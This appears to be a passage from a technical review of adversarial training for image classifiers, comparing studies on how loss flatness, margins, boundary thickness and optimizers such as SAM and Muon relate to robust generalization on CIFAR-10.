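| AT | 10.7 | 62.8 | 1.21 | 6.48 |

Entropy-SGD is an optimizer designed to find wide valleys in the loss. It gave the flattest minimum of all 19 methods by the average-case measure, but its robust test error was almost ten points higher than that of AT with unlabelled images. SiLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, gave a sharper minimum than plain AT by the same measure but a slightly lower test error. Label smoothing nearly halved the average-case measure but hardly reduced the number of errors.

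The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was 5,773 for Entropy-SGD and 1,990 for AT, which makes the Entropy-SGD network look almost three times as sharp. Stutz and colleagues found no correlation between this eigenvalue and robustness across methods, although it tracked overfitting during the single AT run. The eigenvalue also depends on the scale of the weights, so it is a poor basis for comparing networks.

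The average-case relationship was still visible when the random weight changes were half or twice as large. It also appeared when Stutz and colleagues measured flatness on training images, although the networks were more scattered around the trend. Flatter networks also tended to have a smaller gap in robust loss, and their robust loss rose less between the best epoch and the last.

### Flat networks had fitted their training images less closely

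The 19 methods fall into two groups. In nine, the attack still succeeded on at least 30% of the training images, and average-case flatness was 0.50 or less (lower values mean flatter minima). In the other ten, the attack succeeded on at most 21%, and average-case flatness was 0.57 or more. So the nine methods with the flattest minima also fit the attacked training images least closely.

The correlation between average-case flatness and robust test error comes entirely from the difference between these two groups. Kendall's τ is 0.49 across all 19 methods, but 0.00 within the nine loosely fitted networks and −0.02 within the ten closely fitted ones. Stutz and colleagues don't report τ, but it can be calculated from their results.

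With so few networks in each group, chance alone could move τ by about 0.25 in either direction, so a moderate correlation within the groups is still possible. The calculation also uses robust error, whereas the correlation of 0.85 is with robust loss and covers more networks. Still, the calculation raises the possibility that flatness predicts robustness mainly by showing which networks have overfitted. Stutz and colleagues note that the methods that avoid robust overfitting do so by preventing the network from completely fitting its attacked training images. They interpret flatness as the reason this helps, but the data would look much the same if a looser fit caused both the flatness and the robustness.

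### Flatness among the 1,344 networks

Kim and colleagues measured flatness on the training set for every network in their grid of training settings. The table shows Kendall's τ between each flatness measure and the gap, between each measure and robust test accuracy, and between each measure and the gap when networks with a PGD cross-entropy above 1.5 are left out. As before, that limit excludes the non-robust networks. For every measure, a higher value means a sharper minimum.

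| Measure | τ with gap | τ with robust test accuracy | τ with gap, cross-entropy ≤ 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case flatness | −0.36 | −0.42 | −0.15 |
| Estimated sharpness, benign | −0.07 | 0.18 | −0.26 |
| Estimated sharpness, PGD | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.02 |
| Scale-adjusted sharpness, benign | 0.04 | 0.33 | −0.29 |
| Scale-adjusted sharpness, PGD | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.03 |
| PAC-Bayes measure ($1/\sigma'$), benign | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
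| PAC-Bayes measure ($1/\sigma'$), PGD | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

Most of the correlations with the gap are close to zero or negative, whereas a positive correlation would mean that flatter minima go with smaller gaps. The exception is the PAC-Bayes measure on PGD examples, at 0.59, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the measure separating robust networks from non-robust ones. Non-robust networks score below 5, which counts as very flat, and have almost no gap, while robust networks score above 5. The correlation falls to 0.26 under the cross-entropy limit and to −0.19 among networks with nearly equal PGD cross-entropy.

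The same measure has a τ of 0.61 with robust test accuracy, so networks that were sharper by this measure tended to be more robust. This is the opposite of what the theory suggests, and the non-robust networks probably explain much of this correlation too.

Kim and colleagues conclude that flatness measures do not reliably indicate robust generalization. They cite a similar result for standard training from *A modern look at the relationship between sharpness and generalization* (2023), by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues. According to Kim and colleagues, Andriushchenko's team found that flatter solutions generalized worse to data from a different distribution, and warned against assuming that a lower value of a measure always means better generalization. In 2021, by contrast, Stutz and colleagues could cite the large study by Jiang and colleagues as evidence that worst-case flatness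 reliably predicted ordinary generalization.

### Why sharper networks can have smaller gaps

Among networks under the cross-entropy limit, Kim and colleagues report that estimated sharpness on benign images has a strong negative correlation with the gap when networks are trained to the end, and a correlation close to zero when they are stopped early. The average τ is −0.32 when early stopping is held fixed, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Since there are only two groups, their correlations must be about −0.59 and −0.05.

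The way they calculate estimated sharpness, with a single step of length $\rho$ along the gradient, suggests an explanation. For a small step, the loss rises by approximately

$$\rho\,\|\nabla_w L\|,$$

so the measure largely reflects the size of the gradient with respect to the weights. A network that has fitted its training images very closely is confident about them, which makes this gradient small and the minimum look flat. Close fitting is also what produces a large gap.

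Two other results support this explanation. Under the cross-entropy limit, the size of the weight gradient has a τ of −0.34 with the gap, close to the −0.26 for estimated sharpness. Early stopping halts training before the network fits the training images so closely, which would leave less variation in fit for the measure to detect.

We therefore can't conclude that moving a network to a sharper minimum would reduce its gap. The correlation may arise only because networks with large gaps have very small gradients on their training images.

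### Comparing the studies on the same terms

Stutz and colleagues' main result is a correlation of 0.85 between average-case flatness and robust test loss. Kim and colleagues' main result is −0.36, but they correlated average-case flatness with the gap in robust error, and their study differs in other ways too.

| | Stutz and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images used to measure flatness | Mainly 1,000 test images | The whole training set |
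| Networks | ResNet-18, all adversarially trained | Three architectures, one network in seven trained without attacks |
| Main source of variation | Training methods and regularizers | Eight settings, in every combination |
| Early stopping | Off by default | On for half the networks |

Using Kendall's τ and robust error for both studies removes the difference in targets.

| τ of average-case flatness with | 19 methods, Stutz and colleagues | 1,344 networks, Kim and colleagues |
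|---|---|---|
| Robust test error | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Robust generalization gap | 0.67 | −0.36 |

The studies agree on robust test error, since a τ of −0.42 with accuracy is the same as 0.42 with error. Kim and colleagues also calculated τ with robust test accuracy separately for each training method. The average was still −0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so the correlation isn't just a result of including networks from standard training.

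The correlations with the robust generalization gap, however, have opposite signs even with the same target. Networks with little robustness account for part of the difference. Removing them weakens the correlation in Kim and colleagues' study from −0.36 to −0.15.

Another part of the disagreement comes from which settings each study varied. Among the remaining networks, τ was slightly positive when only the training method (0.12) or only the optimizer (0.14) changed, but clearly negative when only data augmentation (−0.63) or only the number of PGD steps (−0.48) changed. Stutz and colleagues mostly compared methods and regularizers, and their standard recipe kept random crops and flips and seven PGD steps. Their networks therefore differed mostly in the ways that gave a positive correlation in the other study.

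It probably also matters whether flatness is measured on training or test images, and early stopping offers the clearest comparison. Stutz and colleagues measured flatness on test images and found that early stopping led to flatter minima. Among pairs of networks under the cross-entropy limit that differed only in early stopping, the network that was sharper on training images had the smaller gap slightly more often (τ = −0.22). Early stopping normally reduces the gap, so the early-stopped network was probably the sharper one in many of these pairs. An overfitted network can be flat on the images it has memorized but sharp on new ones.

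The choice of images can't be the whole explanation, because Stutz and colleagues found the same trend, though weaker, on training images. Measuring the 1,344 networks on test images would help separate the effects of the images from those of the networks.

The studies' results are also similar for networks that fitted their training images about equally well. Average-case flatness was little help in choosing between such networks. Within Kim and colleagues' bins of similar PGD cross-entropy, where the gap depends mainly on robust test error, average-case flatness had a τ of only −0.12 with the gap. The correlations within each group of Stutz and colleagues' methods were also close to zero.

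Other flatness measures may be more informative than average-case flatness. In Kim and colleagues' regressions for robust test accuracy, the three best additions to PGD cross-entropy were all flatness measures: the PAC-Bayes measure on PGD examples, the same measure on benign examples, and scale-adjusted sharpness on benign images. They explained between 40% and 48% of the variance, compared with 12% for average-case flatness.

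The results suggest that at equal training fit, the sharper network was more often the more robust one. Scale-adjusted sharpness on benign images had a positive τ with robust test accuracy, and both versions of the PAC-Bayes measure had a negative τ with the gap within the bins.

### Experiments on the Weight-Curvature Index

The Weight-Curvature Index combines flatness with the size of the weights, so it could in principle succeed where flatness alone fails. The evidence comes from the first version of *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (Xu and Zhang, 2024), which proposed the index. Xu and Zhang trained a ResNet-18 with AT for 200 epochs on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and plotted the index alongside the gaps in robust loss and robust error. The curves followed similar trends, particularly during robust overfitting, although the index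 fluctuated more on SVHN. The size of the weights had the most influence on the index until the learning rate fell at epoch 100, after which the Hessian trace had the most influence.

They then repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with plain AT, with a weight penalty, and with two kinds of data augmentation, cutout (which hides part of each image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images). The index again followed the gap.

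The paper calls this a strong correlation but doesn't report a coefficient. The data come from only nine to eleven independent training runs, depending on whether the plain AT runs in the second set are new. The hundreds of points along the curves don't make up for the small number of runs, because successive epochs of one run are not independent and both quantities rise during overfitting. The experiments don't test whether the index can rank separately trained networks by their gaps. The appendix also defines the generalization gap as the difference between standard and robust error rates rather than between robust test and training error.

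Xu and Zhang also used the index to control the learning rate. They trained at a rate of 0.1 for 100 epochs and then cut it to 0.01. From then on, they calculated the index after each epoch and adjusted the rate whenever the index exceeded a threshold. The table compares their results on CIFAR-10 with those from a schedule of fixed cuts and a cyclic schedule, which repeatedly raises and lowers the rate.

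| Schedule | Robust test accuracy, last epoch (%) | Robust test accuracy, best epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cuts | 46.35 | 53.04 |
| Cyclic | 50.85 | 52.02 |
| Controlled by the index | 52.98 | 53.80 |

The new schedule nearly eliminated robust overfitting, with a drop of only 0.8 points between the best epoch and the last. However, it gained less than one point over choosing the best epoch under fixed cuts, and it took about six and a half times as long to train.

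It is also unclear how much the index itself contributed. Thresholds from 10 to 100 worked about equally well, which suggests that the index's exact value didn't matter much. Lowering the learning rate slows fitting whatever the reason for lowering it, so a better control would be a network trained with the same sequence of learning rates but without reference to the index. The six other schedules in the comparison don't include such a control.

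### The sharpness that training reaches

The optimizer's step size also affects how sharp a minimum training can reach. For a loss of $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $w$ to $(1-\eta\lambda)w$, which is closer to the minimum only if the curvature $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$. In standard training with full gradients, researchers have observed that the largest Hessian eigenvalue rises to about $2/\eta$ and then oscillates around it, a pattern called the edge of stability.

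In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) adversarially trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 with a constant step size, squared loss and the whole training set in each update. They measured sharpness while holding the current adversarial examples fixed. It rose at first, as in standard training, but then oscillated with a downward trend and ended well below $2/\eta$. Small random changes to the images didn't cause this decline, so it seems to depend on the attack and not just on images that change at every step.

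They explain the difference with a model that has two weights, $x$ and $y$, and one training example with input 0 and target 0. The prediction for an input $z$ is $y(x+z)$, and an attacker can change the input by up to $c$. Training minimizes

$$\max_{|\delta|\le c}\, \ell\big((x+\delta)\,y\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the Huber loss, which is $s^2/2$ for values of $s$ between −1 and 1 and grows linearly outside that range. The attacker's best move is to push $x$ further from zero, which makes the prediction $(|x|+c)\,|y|$ in size.

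Without an attack, the loss is zero whenever $x$ or $y$ is zero. At a point $(0, y)$ the curvature is $y^2$, and gradient descent from the starting points they study settles where this is just below $2/\eta$. With an attack, $(0, y)$ is no longer a minimum unless $y$ is zero, because the attacker can still move the prediction by $c\,|y|$. The only minima left are the points $(x, 0)$, where the curvature is $(|x|+c)^2$. Feng and Paudice prove that training ends with $x$ at most of order $\sqrt{\eta}$, so the final sharpness is at most of order

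$$\eta + c^2.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $c = 0.03$, the edge of stability is at 200, while $\eta + c^2$ is about 0.011. The theorem leaves out a constant factor and requires a small enough step size and a technical assumption about the training path.

In this model, adversarial training reaches a flat minimum because the attack removes all the steep ones. But the final network has $y = 0$ and gives the same answer for every input. The model also has only one example, so there is no generalization gap to study. The result therefore explains how an attack can lower sharpness, but not whether lower sharpness improves robustness on new images.

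Feng and Paudice's result also doesn't contradict the rise in sharpness that Stutz and colleagues saw during overfitting. Feng and Paudice kept the step size constant, whereas Stutz and colleagues trained on small batches and cut the learning rate by a factor of ten, which raises the stability limit $2/\eta$ tenfold.

Feng and Paudice show that if some linear classifier can withstand the attack on every training example, logistic regression with any constant step size converges to the weight direction with the widest worst-case margin. Classifiers trained with different step sizes therefore end up making the same predictions, however sharp the loss was during training. But convergence is very slow. After $t$ steps, the remaining distance is of order $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, which is still 0.19 after a million steps, so classifiers from shorter runs can differ.

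## Does training for one of these properties improve robustness?

Training that widens a classifier's margins, smooths its output or flattens its minimum often makes it more robust, but early stopping alone can give much of the same gain. Perturbing the weights during training gives the clearest improvement beyond early stopping, and has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three percentage points. It is hard to tell whether flatness itself caused that improvement.

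### Why prediction and causation come apart

Training for a property can improve robustness even if the property predicts robustness poorly across networks. Suppose three networks of increasing size have sharpness scores of 1, 2 and 3 and robust test errors of 50%, 45% and 40%, so the larger networks are both sharper and more robust. Flatness training then lowers each network's score by 0.5 and its error by two percentage points. Among the six networks, counting those before and after flatness training, the flatter one has the lower error in only three of the 15 pairs, so τ is −0.6. Although flatness training made each network more robust, the flattest of the six has an error of 48%, compared with 38% for the most robust.

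A measure can also change without affecting the gap. In Kim and colleagues' regression formula, a higher cross-entropy on PGD examples predicts a smaller gap. Dividing all of a network's logits by a suitable constant can raise this cross-entropy from 0.1 to 1.0, and this term alone then lowers the predicted gap by 21 points. The actual gap doesn't change, because the network still gives every image the same label, attacked or not.

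Among the more robust networks, Kim and colleagues compare pairs that differ only in whether training used AWP, a method meant to flatten the minimum. This comparison is the closest their data come to an experiment. In those pairs, average-case flatness correlates only weakly with the robust generalization gap (τ = 0.14), so AWP's effect on flatness poorly predicts its effect on the gap.

### Pushing the boundary away from training images

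The most direct way to widen margins is to train for them. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, do this with max-margin adversarial training (MMA). With $d(x)$ for the input margin, they aim to minimize

$$\sum_{x\ \text{correct}} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - d(x)\} \;+\; \beta \sum_{x\ \text{wrong}} L(w, x, y).$$

Correctly classified images contribute to the objective only while their margin is below a chosen limit, $d_{\max}$. Misclassified images contribute their ordinary loss multiplied by a constant $\beta$.

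The input margin has no simple formula in a deep network, so MMA widens it indirectly. For each correctly classified image, it runs PGD to find an adversarial direction, then searches along that direction for the point where the prediction changes. Training lowers the loss at that point, so the network classifies it correctly and the boundary moves further from the image. Ding and colleagues prove that a small enough step of this kind widens the margin if the search has found the nearest boundary point.

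For the linear classifier from earlier sections, with $w = (2,-1)$ and $x = (0.5, 0.2)$, the nearest boundary point to $x$ is about $(0.23, 0.47)$. A gradient step of size 0.5 to increase the logit margin at that point changes the weights to about $(2.12, -0.77)$, which widens the input margin from 0.27 to 0.31. Multiplying the original weights by 10 would leave the logit margin at that point at zero. Raising confidence by scaling up the weights therefore doesn't lower the loss at the boundary, although it does lower cross-entropy on attacked images that are still classified correctly.

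AT instead lowers the loss at a fixed distance $\varepsilon$. If an image's margin is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the attacked image is already past the boundary, and lowering the loss there may not move the boundary outwards. Ding and colleagues measured the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, using Euclidean distance, and found that MMA left fewer images with small margins, as intended. By the end of training, 20.4% of the images had a margin below 0.05 under MMA, compared with 37.8% under AT.

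Its effect on robustness at the usual budget was much smaller. The table shows test results, as percentages, for the usual threat model. An image counted as robust only if it withstood all 320 PGD attacks, ten aimed at the network itself and the rest transferred from other networks.

| Training | Benign accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT with ε = 8/255 | 85.1 | 46.5 | 12.3 |
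| AT with ε = 16/255 | 68.9 | 46.1 | 22.7 |
| MMA with $d_{\max}$ = 32/255 | 84.4 | 47.2 | 18.9 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 52.9 | 18.2 |

MMA scored 0.7 points higher at 8/255 and 6.6 points higher at 16/255 than AT trained with the usual budget. Wider margins therefore helped mainly against attacks larger than those AT was trained on. AT trained with the larger budget was even more robust at 16/255, but it lost 16 points of benign accuracy. The 0.7-point gain is too small to credit confidently to margin, since the choice of checkpoint alone changed the robust test error of Rice and colleagues' network by about eight points. The comparison also covers only test accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the generalization gap shrank.

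Training for margin also affected smoothness. With the MMA objective alone, the loss around each image became so flat that PGD had trouble finding the boundary, so Ding and colleagues added a loss on benign images to make the surface steeper. A very flat surface could also make PGD overestimate robustness at test time. To check for this, they ran a gradient-free attack on 100 test images, and it found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed. They did not use AutoAttack, a more demanding test.

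### Thickening the boundary

In *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020) tried five changes to adversarial training: a large initial learning rate, two kinds of weight penalty, early stopping, and cutout. All five made the boundary thicker and reduced the robust generalization gap.

However, these changes, which include early stopping, are ordinary ways to limit overfitting, and none of them targets thickness. Yang and colleagues kept only settings that left benign training accuracy above 90%, but networks above that threshold can still differ in how closely they fit the attacked training images. Looser fitting could therefore have caused both the thicker boundary and the smaller gap. A smaller gap also needn't mean that the best checkpoint is more robust, since Rice and colleagues found that weight penalties and standard data augmentation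 did no better than early stopping.

Mixup comes closer to training for thickness. It blends two training images and trains the network to give each class a probability equal to its image's share of the blend. If the images come from different classes and the first has share $t$, the first class's target probability minus the second's is $t - (1-t) = 2t - 1$. Thickness is measured where this difference is between 0 and 0.75, which corresponds to $t$ between 0.5 and 0.875. If the network learns these targets exactly, the boundary takes up 37.5% of the segment between the two images. A classifier that switches abruptly from one confident answer to another has a thickness near zero.

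In experiments without adversarial training, mixup gave thicker boundaries than standard training with a weight penalty, which gave thicker ones than standard training without a penalty. Accuracy on images with blur, noise and other common corruptions followed the same order. Yang and colleagues developed noisy mixup, which also blends training images with random noise. They report that it thickens the boundary further and improves resistance to both attacks and corruptions. But mixup also changes the training images and their labels, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of thickness.

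### Penalizing changes in the output

TRADES adds a penalty to the benign loss. The penalty is the KL divergence between the outputs for the benign and attacked images, multiplied by a weight the trainer chooses.

*Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (Jin, Yi et al., 2023) reports that a penalty weight of 6 is common. At that weight, a network with a benign loss of 0.5 and an average KL divergence of 0.3 has a total loss of $0.5 + 6 \times 0.3 = 2.3$. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability on every image also has a total loss of about 2.3, because its benign loss is $\ln 10$ and its penalty is zero. With a penalty weight of 1, the first network would have a loss of 0.8 and be clearly preferable. A larger weight therefore makes keeping the output constant more important relative to classifying correctly.

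In the comparison by Ding and colleagues, TRADES was 6.5 points more robust than AT at 8/255, with almost the same benign accuracy. But such a lead can depend on the checkpoint. In Stutz and colleagues' AutoAttack results, TRADES was 6.1 points ahead of AT at the end of training, when its penalty also reduced the robust generalization gap. With early stopping, it was only 1.2 points ahead, which is within the sampling error.

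Penalizing the input gradient takes less compute than running an attack. When the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is small, adding $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$ to the benign loss approximates adversarial training. A curvature penalty addresses part of what this approximation omits by discouraging gradients that grow quickly as the image changes.

A gradient penalty is limited because it measures the slope of the loss only at the training image. In the linear example with weights $(2,-1)$, the gradient accounts for about 90% of the rise in loss under attack. With weights $(20,-10)$, the classifier is so confident that the gradient almost vanishes and accounts for only about 16% of the rise. Training could therefore reduce the penalty partly by making the network more confident, without moving the decision boundary.

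Ding and colleagues reviewed earlier defences and found that methods limiting the Lipschitz constant had not achieved strong robustness. Limits imposed only at the training images were often too local, and limits on the whole network often reduced accuracy. Jin and colleagues add that gradient and curvature penalties require considerable computation or memory, and that curvature penalties can lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

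### An optimizer that limits each update

The optimizer can also affect smoothness, because a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms, apart from a constant factor. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, studied Muon, an optimizer that limits how fast these norms can grow. For each weight matrix, Muon accumulates past gradients into an update matrix, then sets all of its nonzero singular values to approximately 1. An update with learning rate $\eta$ can therefore raise the layer's spectral norm by at most about $\eta$. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ meanwhile shrinks the norm by a fraction $\eta\lambda$. If $s$ is the norm before an update, it is at most

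$$(1-\eta\lambda)\,s + \eta$$

afterwards. Growth and shrinkage balance at $s = 1/\lambda$. With the weight decay of 0.0005 used in the experiments, the limit is about 2,000 per layer.

This limit is far too high to guarantee robustness. For a network with ten layers, the product of the layers' spectral norms could be as large as $2{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{33}$. Yan and colleagues measured largest spectral norms between about 1 and 55, and SGD often produced smaller norms than Muon. On a WideResNet-34-10 trained with the usual budget, Muon still reached a robust accuracy of 46.7% at its best checkpoint, compared with 44.1% for SGD. On a ResNet-18, SGD reached 45.8% and Muon 43.9%.

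Smaller spectral norms therefore probably don't explain Muon's advantage on the larger network. Yan and colleagues suggest that the balance between a layer's largest and smallest singular values matters more than their size. In their ResNet-18 experiments, the ratio of the largest to the smallest stayed around 5 with Muon and was similar with SGD. With AdamW, it rose to about 50, and robustness was lower. But optimizers differ in many ways, so a comparison of three can't show that this ratio caused the difference in robustness.

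Yan and colleagues describe these robustness scores as results under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. For all three optimizers, they report AutoAttack scores that match the APGD scores to two decimal places. AutoAttack normally finds errors that APGD misses, so one of the labels may be wrong.

### Training with perturbed weights

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Dongxian Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a network to keep its robust loss low even after a harmful change to its weights. It minimizes

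$$\max_{\nu \in B_\gamma(w)} R(w+\nu) \;=\; R(w) + \Big[\max_{\nu \in B_\gamma(w)} R(w+\nu) - R(w)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the robust training loss and $B_\gamma(w)$ limits the change in each layer to a fraction $\gamma$ of that layer's size. The term in square brackets is worst-case flatness, so AWP trains for a low robust loss and a flat minimum together. One training step works as follows.

1. Attack the images in the batch with PGD.
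2. Move the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss on the attacked images most.
3. Shrink the change in any layer where it exceeds the limit.
4. Compute the gradient at the changed weights and use it to update them.
5. Subtract the change made in steps 2 and 3.

In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) made the minimum flatter and reduced the gap between robust training and test error by 40.9 points. But 32.4 of those points came from higher robust error on the training images, and only 8.5 from lower robust error on the test images. Early stopping lowered the robust test error of adversarial training by 8.2 points, so on this evidence it improved robustness almost as much as AWP.

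Comparing best checkpoints gives stronger support for AWP, because both networks already benefit from early stopping. On a WideResNet-34-10, Jin and colleagues report AutoAttack accuracy of 53.0% for TRADES and 56.2% for TRADES with AWP. Benign accuracy also rose slightly, from 84.7% to 85.2%. Avoiding late overfitting can't explain the gain in robustness, although AWP may still have changed how closely the network fitted its training images before the best checkpoint.

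Jin and colleagues tested random weight changes instead of harmful ones. Their method adds a small amount of Gaussian noise $u$ to the weights and applies the TRADES penalty to the noisy network. For each batch, they draw one noise sample and run ten PGD steps against the network with that noise. Repeating the training step for many noise samples would be slow, so they approximate the noisy output with a Taylor series,

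$$f_{w+u}(x) \approx f_w(x) + f_w'(x)^\top u + \tfrac12\,u^\top f_w''(x)\,u,$$

where the derivatives are with respect to the weights. The penalty then compares each term for the benign image with the same term for the attacked image. Using only the first term gives ordinary TRADES. The other two encourage the network to respond to weight noise in the same way on both images, so the method combines smoothness with flatness.

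The table compares both kinds of weight change under AutoAttack. Robust accuracies are percentages on CIFAR-10.

| Weight change | Base method and checkpoint | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | AT on ResNet-18, last epoch | 37.2 | 45.7 |
| AWP | TRADES on WideResNet-34-10, best epoch | 53.0 | 56.2 |
| Random noise | TRADES on WideResNet-34-10, best epoch | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Random noise | TRADES with AWP on WideResNet-34-10, best epoch | 56.2 | 57.4 |

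Random noise added 1.2 points in both comparisons, and Jin and colleagues say that results varied by less than 0.4 points between runs. On a ResNet-18, however, varying the strength of the two extra terms between 0.05 and 0.4 gave accuracies of 48.4%, 49.7%, 50.3%, 48.9% and 49.6%. These swings are as large as the gain and show no steady trend. Averaging the weights from several checkpoints, which takes less computation and also finds flatter minima, had already reached 49.4% on the same architecture. On the WideResNet, the random-noise method took 42% longer to train than TRADES and used about twice as much memory.

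It is also unclear whether random noise made the minimum flatter. Jin and colleagues illustrate flatness with plots of how the loss changes as the image changes, which are evidence of smoothness rather than flatness. All of these results come from training without extra images. They are useful for comparing methods up to 2023, but they don't show how robust the best current classifiers are.

### Sharpness-aware minimization, with and without attacks

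Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) uses nearly the same steps as AWP, but its standard form doesn't attack the images. It moves the weights a fixed distance in the direction that raises the ordinary loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. In 2024, Yihao Zhang and colleagues argued that SAM and adversarial training are dual to each other, since SAM perturbs the weights and adversarial training perturbs the images.

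The first-layer identity from earlier makes this plausible. But SAM uses one weight change for a whole batch, and a network can tolerate any such shared change and still fail when an attacker perturbs each image differently, as in the example of the 100 one-pixel images. SAM alone could give some protection against small attacks, but there is little reason to expect it to replace adversarial training at the usual perturbation size.

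Yan and colleagues combined SAM with adversarial training on a WideResNet-34-10. The table shows robust accuracy at 8/255, in percent.

| Optimizer | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 44.1 | 37.2 |
| Muon | 46.7 | 43.8 |
| SAM | 46.1 | 46.2 |

SAM was 9.0 points more robust than SGD at the end of training, but only 2.0 points more robust when both used their best checkpoint. Early stopping alone recovers 6.9 of the 9.0 points for SGD. SAM's last checkpoint was as good as its best, so its practical advantage was not having to choose a stopping point. Muon reduced the drop in robustness from the best checkpoint to the last but didn't eliminate it, and Yan and colleagues still recommend early stopping with Muon.

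The results don't include flatness for these networks, so they don't show how much of SAM's gain came from a flatter minimum. SAM didn't improve robust accuracy on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. SAM's best checkpoint reached 28.1%, compared with 31.0% for SGD.

### Flattening the choice of weights to keep

Experiments on pruning show that the effect of flatness training can depend on what is perturbed during training. Adversarial pruning removes most of a network's weights while trying to preserve its robustness. Many methods score each weight's importance, keep the highest-scoring weights and adjust the scores to lower the robust loss. A small change in the scores can change which weights remain.

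In *S2AP*, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply the idea behind AWP to these scores. At each step, they shift the scores in a direction that increases the loss, compute the gradient there, update the scores and undo the shift. After choosing which weights to keep, they train those weights further with AWP.

The robust loss became flatter with respect to the scores, both by the largest Hessian eigenvalue and by the rise in loss under a harmful change. On CIFAR-10, Piras and colleagues tested two pruning methods on three architectures, removing between 80% and 99% of the weights. AutoAttack accuracy improved in 23 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 0.7 points and at most 1.3. They chose the size of the score change from six values according to robust accuracy. If they measured that accuracy on the test images, the selection may account for some of these small gains.

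They also compared the choice of weights on a ResNet-18 before any further training. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over both pruning methods and all four pruning levels.

| Change made while choosing weights | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.6 |
| Harmful change to the scores | 46.1 |
| Harmful change to the weights (AWP) | 43.9 |

Changing the scores helped slightly, but in all eight settings AWP gave worse results than making no change. Only the scores can adapt during this stage, because the weights keep their pretrained values. A harmful change to the weights therefore makes the loss harder to reduce without directly making the choice of weights more stable. Piras and colleagues suggest stability as a possible explanation for the difference but have no formal account of it.

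Their results also leave open the effect on the difference between training and test robustness. They define the "robust generalization gap" as benign test accuracy minus robust test accuracy, which can shrink without any change in that difference.

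## Do the findings hold for other models, attacks and training settings?

The link between margins and the robust generalization gap also appears among more than 100 published classifiers, including transformers and networks trained on synthetic images. It is less clear whether the link holds when comparing classifiers in this group that fit their training data equally well. A stronger attack hardly changes the results for most of the models tested, but it changes them greatly for a few. Experiments with standard training give another reason for caution, because many generalization measures differ severalfold between equally accurate networks.

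### More than 100 published models

Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis on pretrained models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They calculated τ between each measure and the gap for each dataset, and looked for measures with an absolute τ of at least 0.25 on all three. Probability margin, cross-entropy and input-gradient norm met this condition on both benign images and PGD10 examples.

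A τ of 0.25 is a low threshold, since two rankings without ties reach it by ordering 62.5% of pairs the same way. Still, the result for the benign margin is consistent with the earlier findings. Among the 1,344 networks, the margin's correlation with the gap was weak until the non-robust networks were excluded, and RobustBench consists mainly of robust models.

Kim and colleagues didn't know how the RobustBench models had been trained, including which used early stopping, so they couldn't compare models that differ in only one setting. If half of the models were early-stopped, for example, those models would probably have both narrower training margins and smaller gaps. Margin could then correlate with the gap only because both depend on early stopping. Kim and colleagues also didn't limit their RobustBench comparisons to models with similar PGD cross-entropy, a step that removed most of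 the correlations among the 1,344 networks.

The path norm correlated with the gap in the controlled experiment, but hardly at all across the mixed collection of models on RobustBench. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds the network an image whose values are all 1, and adds up the logits. Its τ with the gap was 0.35 among the 1,344 networks and 0.63 among those with a PGD cross-entropy of at most 1.5. On RobustBench, it was only 0.02 for CIFAR-10 and 0.09 for CIFAR-100. Comparing only models with the same architecture raised these values to 0.24 and 0.55. Kim and colleagues suspect that the correlation on CIFAR-10 remained weak because the models differed in activation functions and training data.

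The RobustBench pool includes transformers and models trained on synthetic images, but Kim and colleagues don't report separate correlations for them, so a correlation across the whole pool could come mostly from convolutional networks. The 1,344 networks are all ResNets or WideResNets attacked with a limit on the largest pixel change, and the rankings may not carry over to other limits. For example, the Euclidean input-gradient norm matches a Euclidean limit better than a largest-pixel limit, so its correlation with the gap could change.

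### When a stronger attack changes the gap

Kim and colleagues used PGD10 because AutoAttack would have taken at least a year on six GPUs. As a check, they computed the gap with both attacks for 30 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. With two exceptions, the relationship between the two gaps was nearly linear. If it were exactly linear and increasing, the models would rank the same under both attacks and τ wouldn't change. However, most of these models had PGD gaps between roughly 10 and 25 points, a much narrower range than the 0 to 70 points in the main experiment.

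The two exceptions were the MMA model of Ding and colleagues and a model that Chawin Sitawarin and colleagues trained with a method called progressive hardening. Kim and colleagues leave the cause open. For MMA, it may be the very flat loss that interfered with PGD during training.

A weak attack distorts the measured gap between training and test robust error when it misses more errors on one set than on the other. Suppose a network's true robust error is 30% on training images and 54% on test images, a gap of 24 points. If PGD misses five points of error on both sets, the measured gap is still 24 points. If it misses 15 points on the training set and five on the test set, the measured gap is 34 points. Missing more errors on the training set is plausible because PGD tends to fail where a network is extremely confident, and networks are usually more confident on their training images.

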